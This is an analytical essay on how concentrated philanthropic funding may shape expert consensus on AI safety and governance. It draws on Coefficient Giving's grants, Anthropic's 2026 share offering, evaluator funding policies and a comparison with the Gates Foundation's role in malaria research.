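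Coefficient Giving then raised its technical safety grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Subtracting the 2025 figure from $400 million leaves about $243 million for everything else. This remainder includes most of its support for AI strategy and governance, but also courses and training programmes, so it is only a loose upper limit on governance grants. The split between technical and governance funding matters because a technical researcher who falls out with a funder can often find work at an AI company, while someone who studies how governments should restrain those companies may not want to.

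Governments and AI companies also pay for safety work, but it is hard to say how much. A researcher who trains a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, and somebody has to decide how much of that salary counts as safety spending. Invented amounts can at least show how much the choice of denominator matters:

| Money counted | Total | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|---|
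| The funders above, in 2025 | $554 million | 72% |
| Plus an assumed $150 million from governments | $704 million | 57% |
| Plus an assumed $1 billion spent inside AI companies | $1.7 billion | 23% |

The first two rows are more useful for judging agreement about AI strategy, although a critic can quote the first row and a defender the third to describe the same field. Counting company salaries makes Coefficient Giving's share look small, but it doesn't change who pays the researchers outside the companies, and it adds people whose employers have their own stake in the conclusions.

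### An index of concentration

One funder's share doesn't show how the others divide the rest. Economists measure concentration across a whole market with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each funder's share. The index is 1 if one funder pays for everything and 1/n if n funders pay equally, so 1 divided by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration.

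Suppose one funder supplies 50% of the money and ten others supply 5% each:

0.5² + 10 × 0.05² = 0.25 + 0.025 = 0.275

Since 1/0.275 is about 3.6, these eleven funders are as concentrated as 3.6 equal ones. The largest funder accounts for 0.25 of the 0.275, so replacing the ten small funders with a hundred smaller ones would barely raise the equivalent number. That number cannot exceed four while one funder provides half the money.

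The 2025 figures in the table give an index of 0.54, equivalent to about 1.8 equal funders. The 2026 expectations give 0.38, or 2.6 funders. The 2026 figure depends heavily on the guess that Coefficient Giving will spend $1 billion on AI safety. Berger, its chief executive, warned in March that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. If it stayed at $400 million and the other expectations held, Coefficient Giving's share would fall to 34% and the equivalent number of funders would rise to 3.9. But by September it was on track to give away $2 billion across all causes (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*), so a large increase in AI funding looks more likely.

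The equivalent number of funders can overstate the number of independent opinions, because the index depends only on shares of money and counts two funders who take the same advice as two. It also doesn't measure whether a single event could ruin several funders at once, a question that became more pressing in late 2026.

### The windfall of 2026

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Much of the resulting wealth may go to charity, by three routes:

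- **The company.** Anthropic put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. At the closing price on 23 November, they were worth about $74 billion.
- **The staff.** About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer employees pledge. TechCrunch estimated the pledges at $23 billion and the company's matching shares at $53 billion, at a price of $95.
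- **The founders.** All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price.

The founders' pledges are the least certain. Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). According to the same filing, a special share with no economic value gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, so they would keep control of the company even if they honored the pledges.

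Little of this money can move yet. Most shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell, and the founders up to a year. Employees may also put shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no deadline for passing the money on.

It is also unclear how much will go to AI safety. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has mentioned AI's effects on jobs as one possible use of its fund and has ruled out lobbying and political giving. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for donations from the staff. But even a small fraction of the money would be large compared with the field's current funding. On 23 November the company's fund, the staff pledges and the matching shares were together worth about $144 billion. One per cent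 of that is $1.4 billion, about two and a half times what the funders in the table gave to AI safety in 2025.

The OpenAI Foundation could become another very large funder. It owns about 26% of OpenAI and can appoint the company's board. Olson valued the stake at $130 billion, but at the $850 billion valuation OpenAI had reached earlier in 2026, the stake would be worth about $220 billion. The foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers the safety of AI models alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the programme.

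### More donors, one source of wealth

If ten people who got rich from Anthropic each give the same amount, the Herfindahl index is 0.1, the same as for ten equal donors with fortunes in ten different industries. But if Anthropic's share price halves, the first ten will all have half as much to give.

In the first days of trading, when the share price was about $95, TechCrunch valued the company's fund, the staff pledges and the matching shares at $156 billion. Two trading days later, the same shares were worth $12 billion less, a drop larger than the roughly $7 billion Coefficient Giving has given away in its entire history.

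The Public Benefit Fund makes giving depend even more on the company's success. Its board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported as the offering price. If the share price rose from $83 to $124.50, the fund's holding could grow from 5% to 7% of the company, which would more than double the holding's value.

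Stan concluded that independent scrutiny of the most advanced AI is becoming a derivative of AI companies' valuations, in the financial sense of an asset whose value depends on another's. That seems right for organisations that rely on these donors. A crash in AI shares could cut their budgets at the same time, even if each had raised money from many people.

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Good Ventures, invested early in Anthropic. According to a New York Times article quoted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, they moved the investment into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it. It would now be worth billions of dollars. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

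People often describe this stake as Good Ventures' own, but the spokesman's account doesn't establish that, and "billions" could mean a wide range of amounts. The prospectus may not settle either point, because American rules require a company to name holders of more than 5% of its voting shares, and this stake could be much smaller than that. 5% of Anthropic is about $75 billion, so a $5 billion stake would be a third of 1%.

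The stake, whoever holds it, hasn't made Moskovitz an uncritical supporter of the company. On the day of the listing he said that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its rivals should "slow down and stop racing". That counts against the crude theory that investors say whatever will raise the share price. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's employees, who would be criticising their employer and have not given up the right to profit from most of their shares.

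Coefficient Giving, which sometimes supports AI safety and biosecurity work by investing in for-profit companies, has taken a similar step. In October 2026 it promised to donate any equity it receives to a malaria charity, so that by default neither it nor Good Ventures would keep a financial interest in the companies it funds, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The policy applies to future equity from these investments, so it does not obviously cover the couple's older stake in Anthropic.

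The new donors also come largely from the community whose agreement is in question. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Many people joined or invested in Anthropic because they already expected AI to be powerful and dangerous. When they fund others who expect the same, their money may not bring a new point of view to the field.

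Still, wealth of this kind might make funding respond to the facts about one of the four claims, *soon*. If AI progress stalled, AI shares would probably fall, and the people who had predicted rapid progress would lose some of their funding. This would not correct a mistaken belief about *bad*, because AI companies could prosper up to the moment of a catastrophe.

### What the evaluators accept

Organisations that test AI models or measure AI progress have particular reason to care who funds them, because forecasters and governments rely on their results. Their funding policies differ a good deal.

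METR, whose time horizons are now the basis for many forecasts, says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. The companies do give it free use of their models, which it needs for its evaluations. Its list of supporters includes the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED; the Pew Charitable Trusts; Schmidt Sciences; Britain's AI Security Institute; and funds run by Longview. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures are not named, though the list ends with "many others". METR also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office.

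METR used to be less strict. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to donations from individual lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such money made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from company executives and from people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it was stricter still. METR now refuses donations from all lab employees, thousands of whom will soon be able to give.

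Epoch AI, another source of data for forecasters, gets most of its money from grants and donations but also has contracts with government agencies and large AI companies, including Google, according to its *Support us* page. It worked with OpenAI to create a mathematics benchmark. Redwood Research received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and Berger told Smith that infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Transformer found no published policy on donations from frontier lab employees at other nonprofits, namely the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving.

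An evaluator that refuses donations from everyone who works at a frontier company becomes more dependent on its remaining funders, the largest of which is usually Coefficient Giving. METR seems to have avoided this by finding supporters outside the field, such as Pew and the Packard Foundation, which is easier for a well-known organisation than for a new one. Government money can also help because it does not rise and fall with one company's share price, though governments have political interests in what evaluators find.

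### Attempts to spread the funding

The simplest remedy is for a group to limit how much of its money comes from one source. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single funder such as Good Ventures. If a think tank lets Good Ventures fund up to half its budget, each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving has sometimes offered formal one-to-one matches for the same purpose. In both cases, outside donors help decide where Good Ventures' money goes, but only among groups that Good Ventures is willing to support.

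Policy groups have a practical reason to want such limits. A conservative think tank gains credibility from conservative donors, and a European one from European donors. Todd thought that probably more than 20 think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation.

Coefficient Giving also advises more than 20 individual donors to AI safety. It says it can typically offer them grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends in the field. It has an incentive to say so because it is recruiting donors, but the reasoning is plausible, since outside donors can support good groups that Good Ventures avoids.

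This advice diversifies the sources of funding more than the people who decide how to spend it. In the earlier example of one funder at 50% and ten at 5% each, if six of the ten follow the large funder's adviser, that adviser directs 80% of the money. The index for payments is still 0.275, but the index for decisions rises to 0.8² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.65, equivalent to only 1.5 equal decision-makers. Anthropic's new donors could concentrate decisions in the same way. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of the company's executives, though Berger says that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he has basically no idea how much Anthropic's staff will give.

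There may be too few grant evaluators to advise all funders independently. Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving has estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. In late November 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grant investigators for more than $140 million in grants that year.

Regranting lets more people decide what gets funded. A donor divides a budget among several individuals, who can each make grants without the others' approval. This means an unusual project can get funded even if a committee would reject it. Manifund, which works this way and publishes its grants, made 234 grants in 2025 for about $6 million, an average of roughly $26,000. But Coefficient Giving's single grant to Redwood was six times Manifund's total for that year.

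A more elaborate method lets several funders draw on several evaluators. SFF and a related programme have used versions of it to distribute over $100 million, and Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* describes a simpler version open to more donors:

1. Evaluators examine applications and recommend grants. Any of them can recommend any organisation, even one that hasn't applied.
2. Each funder reads the evaluations, decides how much to entrust to which evaluators, and can see in a simulation where the money would go.
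3. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round. If one is giving $3 million and the other $1 million, they would pay $300,000 and $100,000 towards a $400,000 project.

A project therefore needs only one enthusiastic evaluator with a funder's backing, and no funder has to accept a majority's judgement. The cost-sharing rule also removes a reason to wait for somebody else to pay.

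The decisions' independence still depends on who the evaluators are. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs both the platform and LessWrong, recruits evaluators from its own network and its funders' networks. It arranges debates among the evaluators to improve their recommendations, but these debates may also lead them to make the same mistakes. The initial money came from existing funders of the field, including Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund.

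## How a funder can shape conclusions without buying them

A funder that pays for most of a field can change what the field concludes without asking anyone to say something they don't believe. It can do this in at least five ways: choosing whom to fund, naming the topics it will pay for, training newcomers, leading applicants to guess what it wants, and leaving gaps where law or politics keeps it from giving.

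Funders can change the balance of opinion in a field by choosing whom to fund, because people with grants can work full-time, while many people without them leave. Suppose 200 people want to study AI risk, and 60 of them expect a catastrophe. Without grants, one in ten of each group finds a way to do it, so the field has 6 believers and 14 sceptics. If a funder pays for 40 of the believers, and one in ten of everyone else still finds a way, the field has 42 believers and 14 sceptics. The believers' share rises from 30% to 75% without anyone changing their mind.

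Funders often set topics through calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million for work in 21 technical areas. It starred eight favourites and warned of a "high bar" for three others, including conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI, the listed area closest to AI strategy. Open Philanthropy described such reasoning as extremely challenging, so the high bar may just have reflected how hard such work is to judge. But it still gave anyone hoping to re-examine the case for worrying about AI a reason to choose another project. Open Philanthropy also admitted that the list favoured areas its grant evaluators already knew. The call helped produce more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving.

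Training affects who enters a field and what they learn first. Open Philanthropy's $250,000 grant in 2019 helped start MATS, whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS staff now admit around 100 fellows at a time, 4–7% of applicants. Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's work on building the EA movement, described her team's goal as enlarging "the pool of people motivated and well-positioned" to work on its long-term priorities, such as reducing existential risk. That is a reasonable goal for a funder that believes in those priorities, but it also means that people who study the arguments and remain unconvinced are less likely to become experts in the field.

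Applicants' guesses are harder to observe. In its 2025 call, the funder described two scenarios that worried it, both involving AI systems with goals nobody gave them, and told applicants they might have to connect their proposals to these concerns. A researcher who finds the scenarios far-fetched could write the required paragraph anyway or decide not to apply, even if the funder welcomes critics.

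Finally, the law and donors' politics limit what foundations can support. American law lets private foundations pay for nonpartisan research but taxes them on money they spend on lobbying, so they can more easily fund a report on a policy than a campaign for it. Coefficient Giving has written that some conservative groups that might do helpful work on AI policy may not suit Good Ventures, one of its donors. Such gaps can narrow a field even when the grantmaker's staff would like to fill them.

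### Honest researchers and a biased consensus

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) shows how much a funder can achieve just by choosing whom to support. Its example is drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, which precede most heart attacks. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about whether suppressing these heartbeats would save lives. A cautious group at Harvard tested drugs by counting deaths, which takes years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead measured whether a drug made the heartbeat more regular, which takes days or weeks.

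Drug companies paid for the quicker method and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how American regulators should evaluate the drugs. He recommended the same method before and after he took their money. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. The quicker method gradually became the standard, even among researchers with no industry funding, until a large trial in 1989 showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

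Holman and Bruner then built a computer model in which money cannot influence anyone's judgement:

1. Twenty researchers compare two treatments. The better one works 50% of the time and the worse one 45%.
2. Each researcher has a method that makes each treatment look somewhat better or worse than it is. With some methods, the worse treatment appears to be the better one.
3. In each round, everyone runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever treatment they currently think better. They share the results and update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem.
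4. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the worse treatment appear to work more than 48% of the time.
5. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone still in the field. A researcher who runs twice as many trials is twice as likely to be the one copied.

Suppose twenty researchers each normally run 75 trials, and five of them use a method the company likes. A newcomer has about a 25% chance of copying one of those five. If the company pays for 100 extra trials for each of the five, the chance rises to 44%, and it keeps rising as more funded researchers join. The chance that the favoured method eventually displaces all the others is 25% without funding, about 68% with 20 extra trials each, and about 98% with 100.

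The researchers revise their beliefs in response to results just as they would without the company. The company's money changes only how many trials use each method and which methods newcomers learn.

If all twenty researchers started with the same method, the company would have no basis for choosing among them and its money would have no effect. The more their methods vary, the more easily the company can find some that suit it. This complicates Miller's advice to put more trust in a consensus among diverse people, because a funder can use that diversity when choosing whom to promote.

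A second funder can make the problem worse. When Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that supported the most productive researchers, the agency gave extra money to people whom the company had already made productive. The agency helped only if it ignored industry-funded trials. A new donor to AI strategy could make the same mistake by choosing think tanks with long publication lists, if Open Philanthropy's grants paid for those publications.

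Critics of the model objected that no company could know in advance how each scientist's experiments would turn out. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, therefore simulated a company that had to learn by trial and error which of 100 scientists produced results it liked. The company still disrupted the consensus, but adding a funder that chose scientists at random weakened the effect, so they suggest exploring lotteries among proposals that have passed a quality check.

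The comparison with AI strategy is imperfect. A drug company profits from one answer, whereas Open Philanthropy had no product to sell, although Moskovitz had personally invested in Anthropic. Holman and Bruner also assume that the company prefers the worse treatment. If a funder preferred the most accurate method, the same process would lead the field to the truth faster. Selection makes a consensus depend on the funder's judgement. That judgement may be good, but if it is bad, AI strategists have no equivalent of the 1989 trial to show that their fears of catastrophe were wrong.

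### Following the money into AI governance

AI governance covers the laws, norms and institutions that affect how people build and use AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who later directed Open Philanthropy's programme on it, was always open about wanting to influence policy. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), he takes inspiration from a study of Soviet nuclear weapons that the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations helped to fund in 1991. The researchers briefed two American senators, who introduced a law that led to the dismantling of more than 7,600 warheads.

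Muehlhauser also explains why many policy ideas got no money. The funder often couldn't tell whether achieving a goal, such as tighter regulation, would do good or harm. A $1 million grant that has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise does nothing, produces 40 units on average, at $25,000 each. If it also has a 30% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 10 units and the cost per unit rises to $100,000. A funder's beliefs about which policies could backfire therefore determine which ones look like good value.

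Open Philanthropy's influence is clearest at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET opened in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, which added $42 million in 2021. Almost all of CSET's money came from Open Philanthropy, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). CSET replied that it has complete discretion over its research and that some of its staff emphasise AI's present harms.

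GovAI grew out of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where researchers were writing about the dangers of advanced AI before Open Philanthropy began funding the subject in 2015. Open Philanthropy later gave GovAI $600,000 over three years as general support. Such a grant can help a group grow, but it gives the funder little control over what the group studies next because the group chooses its own topics.

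RAND had advised the American military since the 1940s and had plenty of government money. In the spring of 2023, Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million for research on AI risk and $10 million for biosecurity, and let RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend the money. According to Open Philanthropy, he directed a later $6 million gift to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Matheny had been CSET's founding director, so the funder was backing someone it already knew. A think tank with equally good ideas but a director the funder didn't know would have been less likely to get money on those terms.

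Compute controls, which restrict who can obtain or use advanced chips, also have a mixed history. Western governments limited exports of powerful computers during the Cold War. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* points out that national security hawks support today's chip controls because they want to slow China's military use of AI. They would probably have supported them without a philanthropist's help. Open Philanthropy may have mattered more for a newer idea, building enforcement into the chips themselves. It paid two think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), to study this. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, has credited the export controls partly to years of work behind the scenes, but he does not say how much of that work Open Philanthropy funded.

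AI companies and academics were testing models long before philanthropists got involved. Open Philanthropy supported tests for specific dangers, including Cybench for hacking and LAB-Bench for biology, and national AI safety institutes now use such tests to examine models before release. Other funders joined in, and the 2025 call for proposals listed six other programmes open to researchers. Three belonged to Britain's AI Security Institute and another to the Center for AI Safety, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy. The choice of tests matters because officials can only act on the dangers they measure, and the same money could have paid for better tests of bias or privacy.

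Those present-day harms are the most obvious subject that received little funding. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), say their organisation is typically sceptical of regulation that would do little about worst-case risks. But it's hard to know which other subjects missed out, because Open Philanthropy publishes its grants but not its rejections. The lack of a grant also doesn't prove that the funder disliked an idea. Peter Favaloro, who made its technical safety grants, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back spending and that excellent projects ready for funding were surprisingly scarce.

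### The Horizon fellowships

Politico's investigation focused mainly on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology experts in American government offices and think tanks and pays their salaries. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows in 2022. By October 2023, three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to have a licence to build advanced AI. Other fellows had worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments.

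Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared the fellows would draw attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought licensing would protect companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which had ties to the funder, from smaller competitors. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their backers have an interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

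Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursues no particular policy, doesn't screen for beliefs about AI risk and doesn't direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said his organisation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Both pointed out that other organisations, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows. Levine added that rules for the most powerful models would burden large companies, not start-ups. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licensing that June, which doesn't fit the idea of a network with one agenda.

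The denial of screening needs some qualification. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Someone can be interested in a danger without thinking it likely, but a sceptic who read the first statement might reasonably have expected a cool reception.

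Politico established who paid the fellows and where they worked, but did not identify a bill that changed because of a fellow. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on licensing. The fellow in Senator Todd Young's office worked mainly on biotechnology, and the one at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on a semiconductor and science law. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the investigation in Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". "Covertly" seems too strong, since Politico found many of the placements on Horizon's own website.

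Politico also reports that Jeff Alstott of RAND and Dewey Murdick of CSET testified together before a Senate panel in September 2023 about AI's long-term risks. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". A senator might have counted the two men as witnesses from separate institutions without knowing that Open Philanthropy supported both. They may well have reached their views independently. But if Open Philanthropy's choices helped bring both of them before the panel, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two experts picked at random.

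### Disagreement and reverse causation

Grantees do disagree with the funder and one another. Berger and Oehlsen describe two studies of whether language models could help someone make a biological weapon. One found that the models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens. The other, by RAND, found that current models did not substantially increase the risk of an attack. Open Philanthropy had funded both groups. It also ran a contest for essays that might change its mind about AI risk, and gave the top prize to a Forecasting Research Institute paper that strongly challenged the funder's views. Ben Garfinkel, one of the more sceptical reviewers of Carlsmith's report, came to lead GovAI.

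These cases show that the funder doesn't pay only for agreement. We can't tell from them how often it funds critics, because Berger and Oehlsen naturally chose examples that reflect well on their organisation. A funder can also encourage argument within a topic while deciding which topics people argue about. The two teams disagreed about AI and biological weapons, but both were studying a danger that the funder considered important.

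Berger warned his own staff about this kind of control in Coefficient Giving's letter of March 2026, describing a "strategic funder" trap in which a foundation thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. He saw a virtue in the organisation's older habit of funding any project that is cost-effective enough, because it encourages openness to grantees' own knowledge. But he also wanted his staff to rely on that habit less, take more ownership of large problems and help create new organisations, and he hoped to balance the two approaches. The warning is sensible, though the shift could make the trap harder to avoid.

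Grantees may also have held their views before the funder found them. Muehlhauser's 2020 essay praises work that Paul Scharre of CNAS published in 2019 on how competition over AI could lead to catastrophic accidents, so Scharre was evidently worried about the subject before he received a grant in 2020. Politico noted that grant and wrote that he had "since" advocated licensing advanced AI, which might suggest that the money changed his mind. The dates don't show whether he would have come to favour licensing without the grant.

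If grantees were funded for views they already held, they have a good defence against the charge that they sold their opinions. This is less reassuring to an outsider who wants to know how strongly their agreement counts as evidence, because the company in Holman and Bruner's model also funds people who already hold convenient views. In the example of the 200 would-be researchers, all 42 believers are sincere, but their 75% majority mostly reflects whom the funder chose.

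### Evidence that could separate selection from persuasion

If the funder in that example had instead chosen the 56 people without regard to their views and then persuaded many of them, a survey would find the same 75%. About 17 of them would have expected a catastrophe at the start and 42 at the end. To tell selection from persuasion, someone would have to record what applicants believed before they heard whether they had won a grant, and ask them again a few years later.

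The survey would have to include rejected applicants, since everyone's views may shift when AI improves. If the views of funded and rejected applicants changed in the same way, the grants probably changed nobody's views. The fairest test would compare applicants who narrowly succeeded with those who narrowly failed, or winners with losers in a lottery among good proposals. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto suggest such lotteries, which funders could use to measure their own influence as well as to reduce it.

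Even with a lottery, a person who spends two years studying AI risk on a grant may become more worried either because the evidence is convincing or because colleagues and future funders expect it. Comparing grantees with people who studied the same question for as long on university or government money would help to distinguish these explanations.

Studying the other routes of influence requires different data. To measure topic-setting, researchers could check whether work on Open Philanthropy's eight starred areas grew faster after the 2025 call than work on the ten areas it listed without a star. To detect applicants' guesses about what funders want, they could compare proposals one person sent to several funders, or compare those proposals with the person's anonymous survey answers. An anonymized list of rejected applications would show which subjects people had wanted to study but could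 not.

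## The Gates Foundation and malaria research

In 2008, malaria researchers had a similar argument about a dominant funder, and clinical trials have since tested some of the claims behind it. In the late 1990s, the world spent about $84 million a year on malaria research. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation spent about $1.2 billion on it between 2000 and early 2008, according to The Pharma Letter's *Dispute over Gates Foundation control of malaria drug R&D* (2008).

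Arata Kochi ran the malaria programme at the World Health Organization (WHO). In a memo to WHO's director general, which the New York Times reported in February 2008, he complained that the Gates Foundation's money had left many leading malaria scientists "locked up in a 'cartel'", with each one's funding linked to the others'. He wrote that "each has a vested interest to safeguard the work of the others". *Lessons Learned From Successful Papanicolaou Cytology Cervical Cancer Prevention* quotes this line and applies his warning to cancer screening.

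Kochi feared this would lower the quality of peer review, because the people qualified to judge a study would depend on the same funder as its authors. Suppose 30 scientists are qualified to review a malaria trial and 20 of them have grants from the foundation. If WHO picks three at random, there is a 3% chance that none of them has a grant and a 28% chance that all three do.

He also feared that the foundation would take over WHO's policymaking role by pushing for recommendations based on its favoured research. His example was a dispute over giving malaria drugs to infants whether or not they were infected.

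The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation* (2008) reports the reactions to Kochi's memo. Amir Attaran, a health-policy expert at the University of Ottawa, agreed with Kochi and said that the foundation's malaria chief intimidated scientists. Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health programme, replied that it encouraged "a lot of external review". WHO's spokeswoman said the memo was the view of one department and that the agency had good relations with the foundation.

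### How dominant the foundation was

The Gates Foundation supplied 27% of the world's malaria research money in 2007, 32% in 2008 and 31% in 2009, according to *G-FINDER 2010* (2010), an annual survey of research funding for neglected diseases. The US National Institutes of Health came second in those years with 18–20%. By 2013 the foundation's share had fallen to 22%, according to KFF's *Global Financing for Malaria*. The 2008 figures give a Herfindahl index of about 0.18, equivalent to 5.6 equal funders, even if all drug companies count as one. AI safety's philanthropic funding in 2025 was more concentrated, equivalent to 1.8 equal funders.

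Moran, Guzman and colleagues (2009) explain in *Neglected Disease Research and Development* that the foundation commissioned the G-FINDER surveys. Its critics therefore used data it had paid for to measure its dominance.

McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues (2009) published the fullest analysis of the foundation's grants, *The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation’s grant-making programme for global health*. They counted 1,094 global health grants from 1998 to 2007, worth $8.95 billion, of which 13.7% was for malaria. Twenty organisations shared 65% of the money. WHO, whose independence Kochi wanted to protect, itself received 69 grants worth $336 million. McCoy and colleagues wrote that the foundation seemed to choose grants largely through personal networks rather than independent peer review.

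The Lancet's accompanying editorial, *What has the Gates Foundation done for global health?* (2009), credited the foundation with bringing new money, ambition and political commitment to global health. But it reported that many scientists with long experience in poor countries thought the foundation's large grants were distorting health programmes, for instance by promoting malaria work where other diseases did more harm. The foundation declined the journal's invitation to respond.

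Nine of its malaria grantees did respond. Targett, Alonso and colleagues (2009) wrote in *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation* that the analysis had missed money Western institutions passed on. In six malaria programmes they worked on, most of the funding went to developing countries. They also said their own proposals had gone through rigorous review.

They were probably right on both points. McCoy and colleagues had admitted that they could not trace money passed on to other groups. They had also worked from grant descriptions on websites, whereas the grantees had been through the review process. But the letter doesn't help much in deciding whether Kochi was right about a cartel, because grantees protecting their funder would have written much the same letter as grantees correcting an unfair article.

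### The infant-treatment dispute

In 2001, a trial of about 700 infants in Ifakara, Tanzania, found that a full dose of the malaria drug sulphadoxine-pyrimethamine, given at several routine vaccination visits, prevented 59% of malaria episodes. In 2003, researchers formed a consortium with money from the Gates Foundation to test the treatment elsewhere. Its members included the foundation itself and staff from WHO and UNICEF.

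The consortium expected to have enough evidence for a WHO recommendation by the end of 2005, and it set up a "Policy Platform" inside WHO to prepare the evidence for review. One person involved later told D'Souza and Parkhurst that the consortium's biggest mistake was assuming in advance that the data would support going ahead (*When “Good Evidence” Is Not Enough*, 2018).

The later results were much less impressive. The table's figures come from *Brokering the boundary between science and advocacy* (Oliveira Cruz and Walt, 2012).

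| Trial site | Main source of money | Malaria episodes prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Ifakara, Tanzania | WHO research programme | 59% |
| Navrongo, Ghana | British government | 30% |
| Manhiça, Mozambique | Consortium and a Spanish bank's foundation | 21% |
| Kumasi, Ghana | German government | 21% |
| Tamale, Ghana | German government and a Berlin hospital | 32% |
| Lambaréné, Gabon | Consortium and German government | 23% |
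| Kisumu, Kenya | Consortium | 26% |
| Korogwe and Same, Tanzania | Consortium | −7% (no clear effect) |

Every later estimate was below 42%, the bottom of the first trial's margin of error. The trials with consortium money also found less benefit on average than the three later ones paid for by governments and the hospital. The sites differed too much for a fair comparison, and the parasites at Korogwe and Same were highly resistant to the drug. Still, if the foundation's money had biased the results towards its favoured treatment, we would expect the opposite pattern.

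WHO's expert group recommended the treatment in October 2006, when three of the six main trials were still unpublished. Early in 2007, final results arrived from the trials in Kumasi and Tamale, which did not depend mainly on the foundation. They included severe skin reactions and signs that anaemia might rebound after treatment. These findings led WHO to cancel the last stage of its review, and in October 2007 the expert group withdrew its recommendation.

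By then the foundation had asked the US Institute of Medicine for a separate assessment, which some people at WHO saw as an attempt to bypass the agency. The Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of the Role of Intermittent Preventive Treatment for Malaria in Infants* (2008) called the treatment promising and worth further investment, but warned about drug supply, resistance and whether communities would accept it. The institute was part of the US National Academies, and McCoy and colleagues list the National Academy of Sciences as a grantee, with $23 million. Kochi could reasonably have asked how many qualified reviewers had no connection to the foundation.

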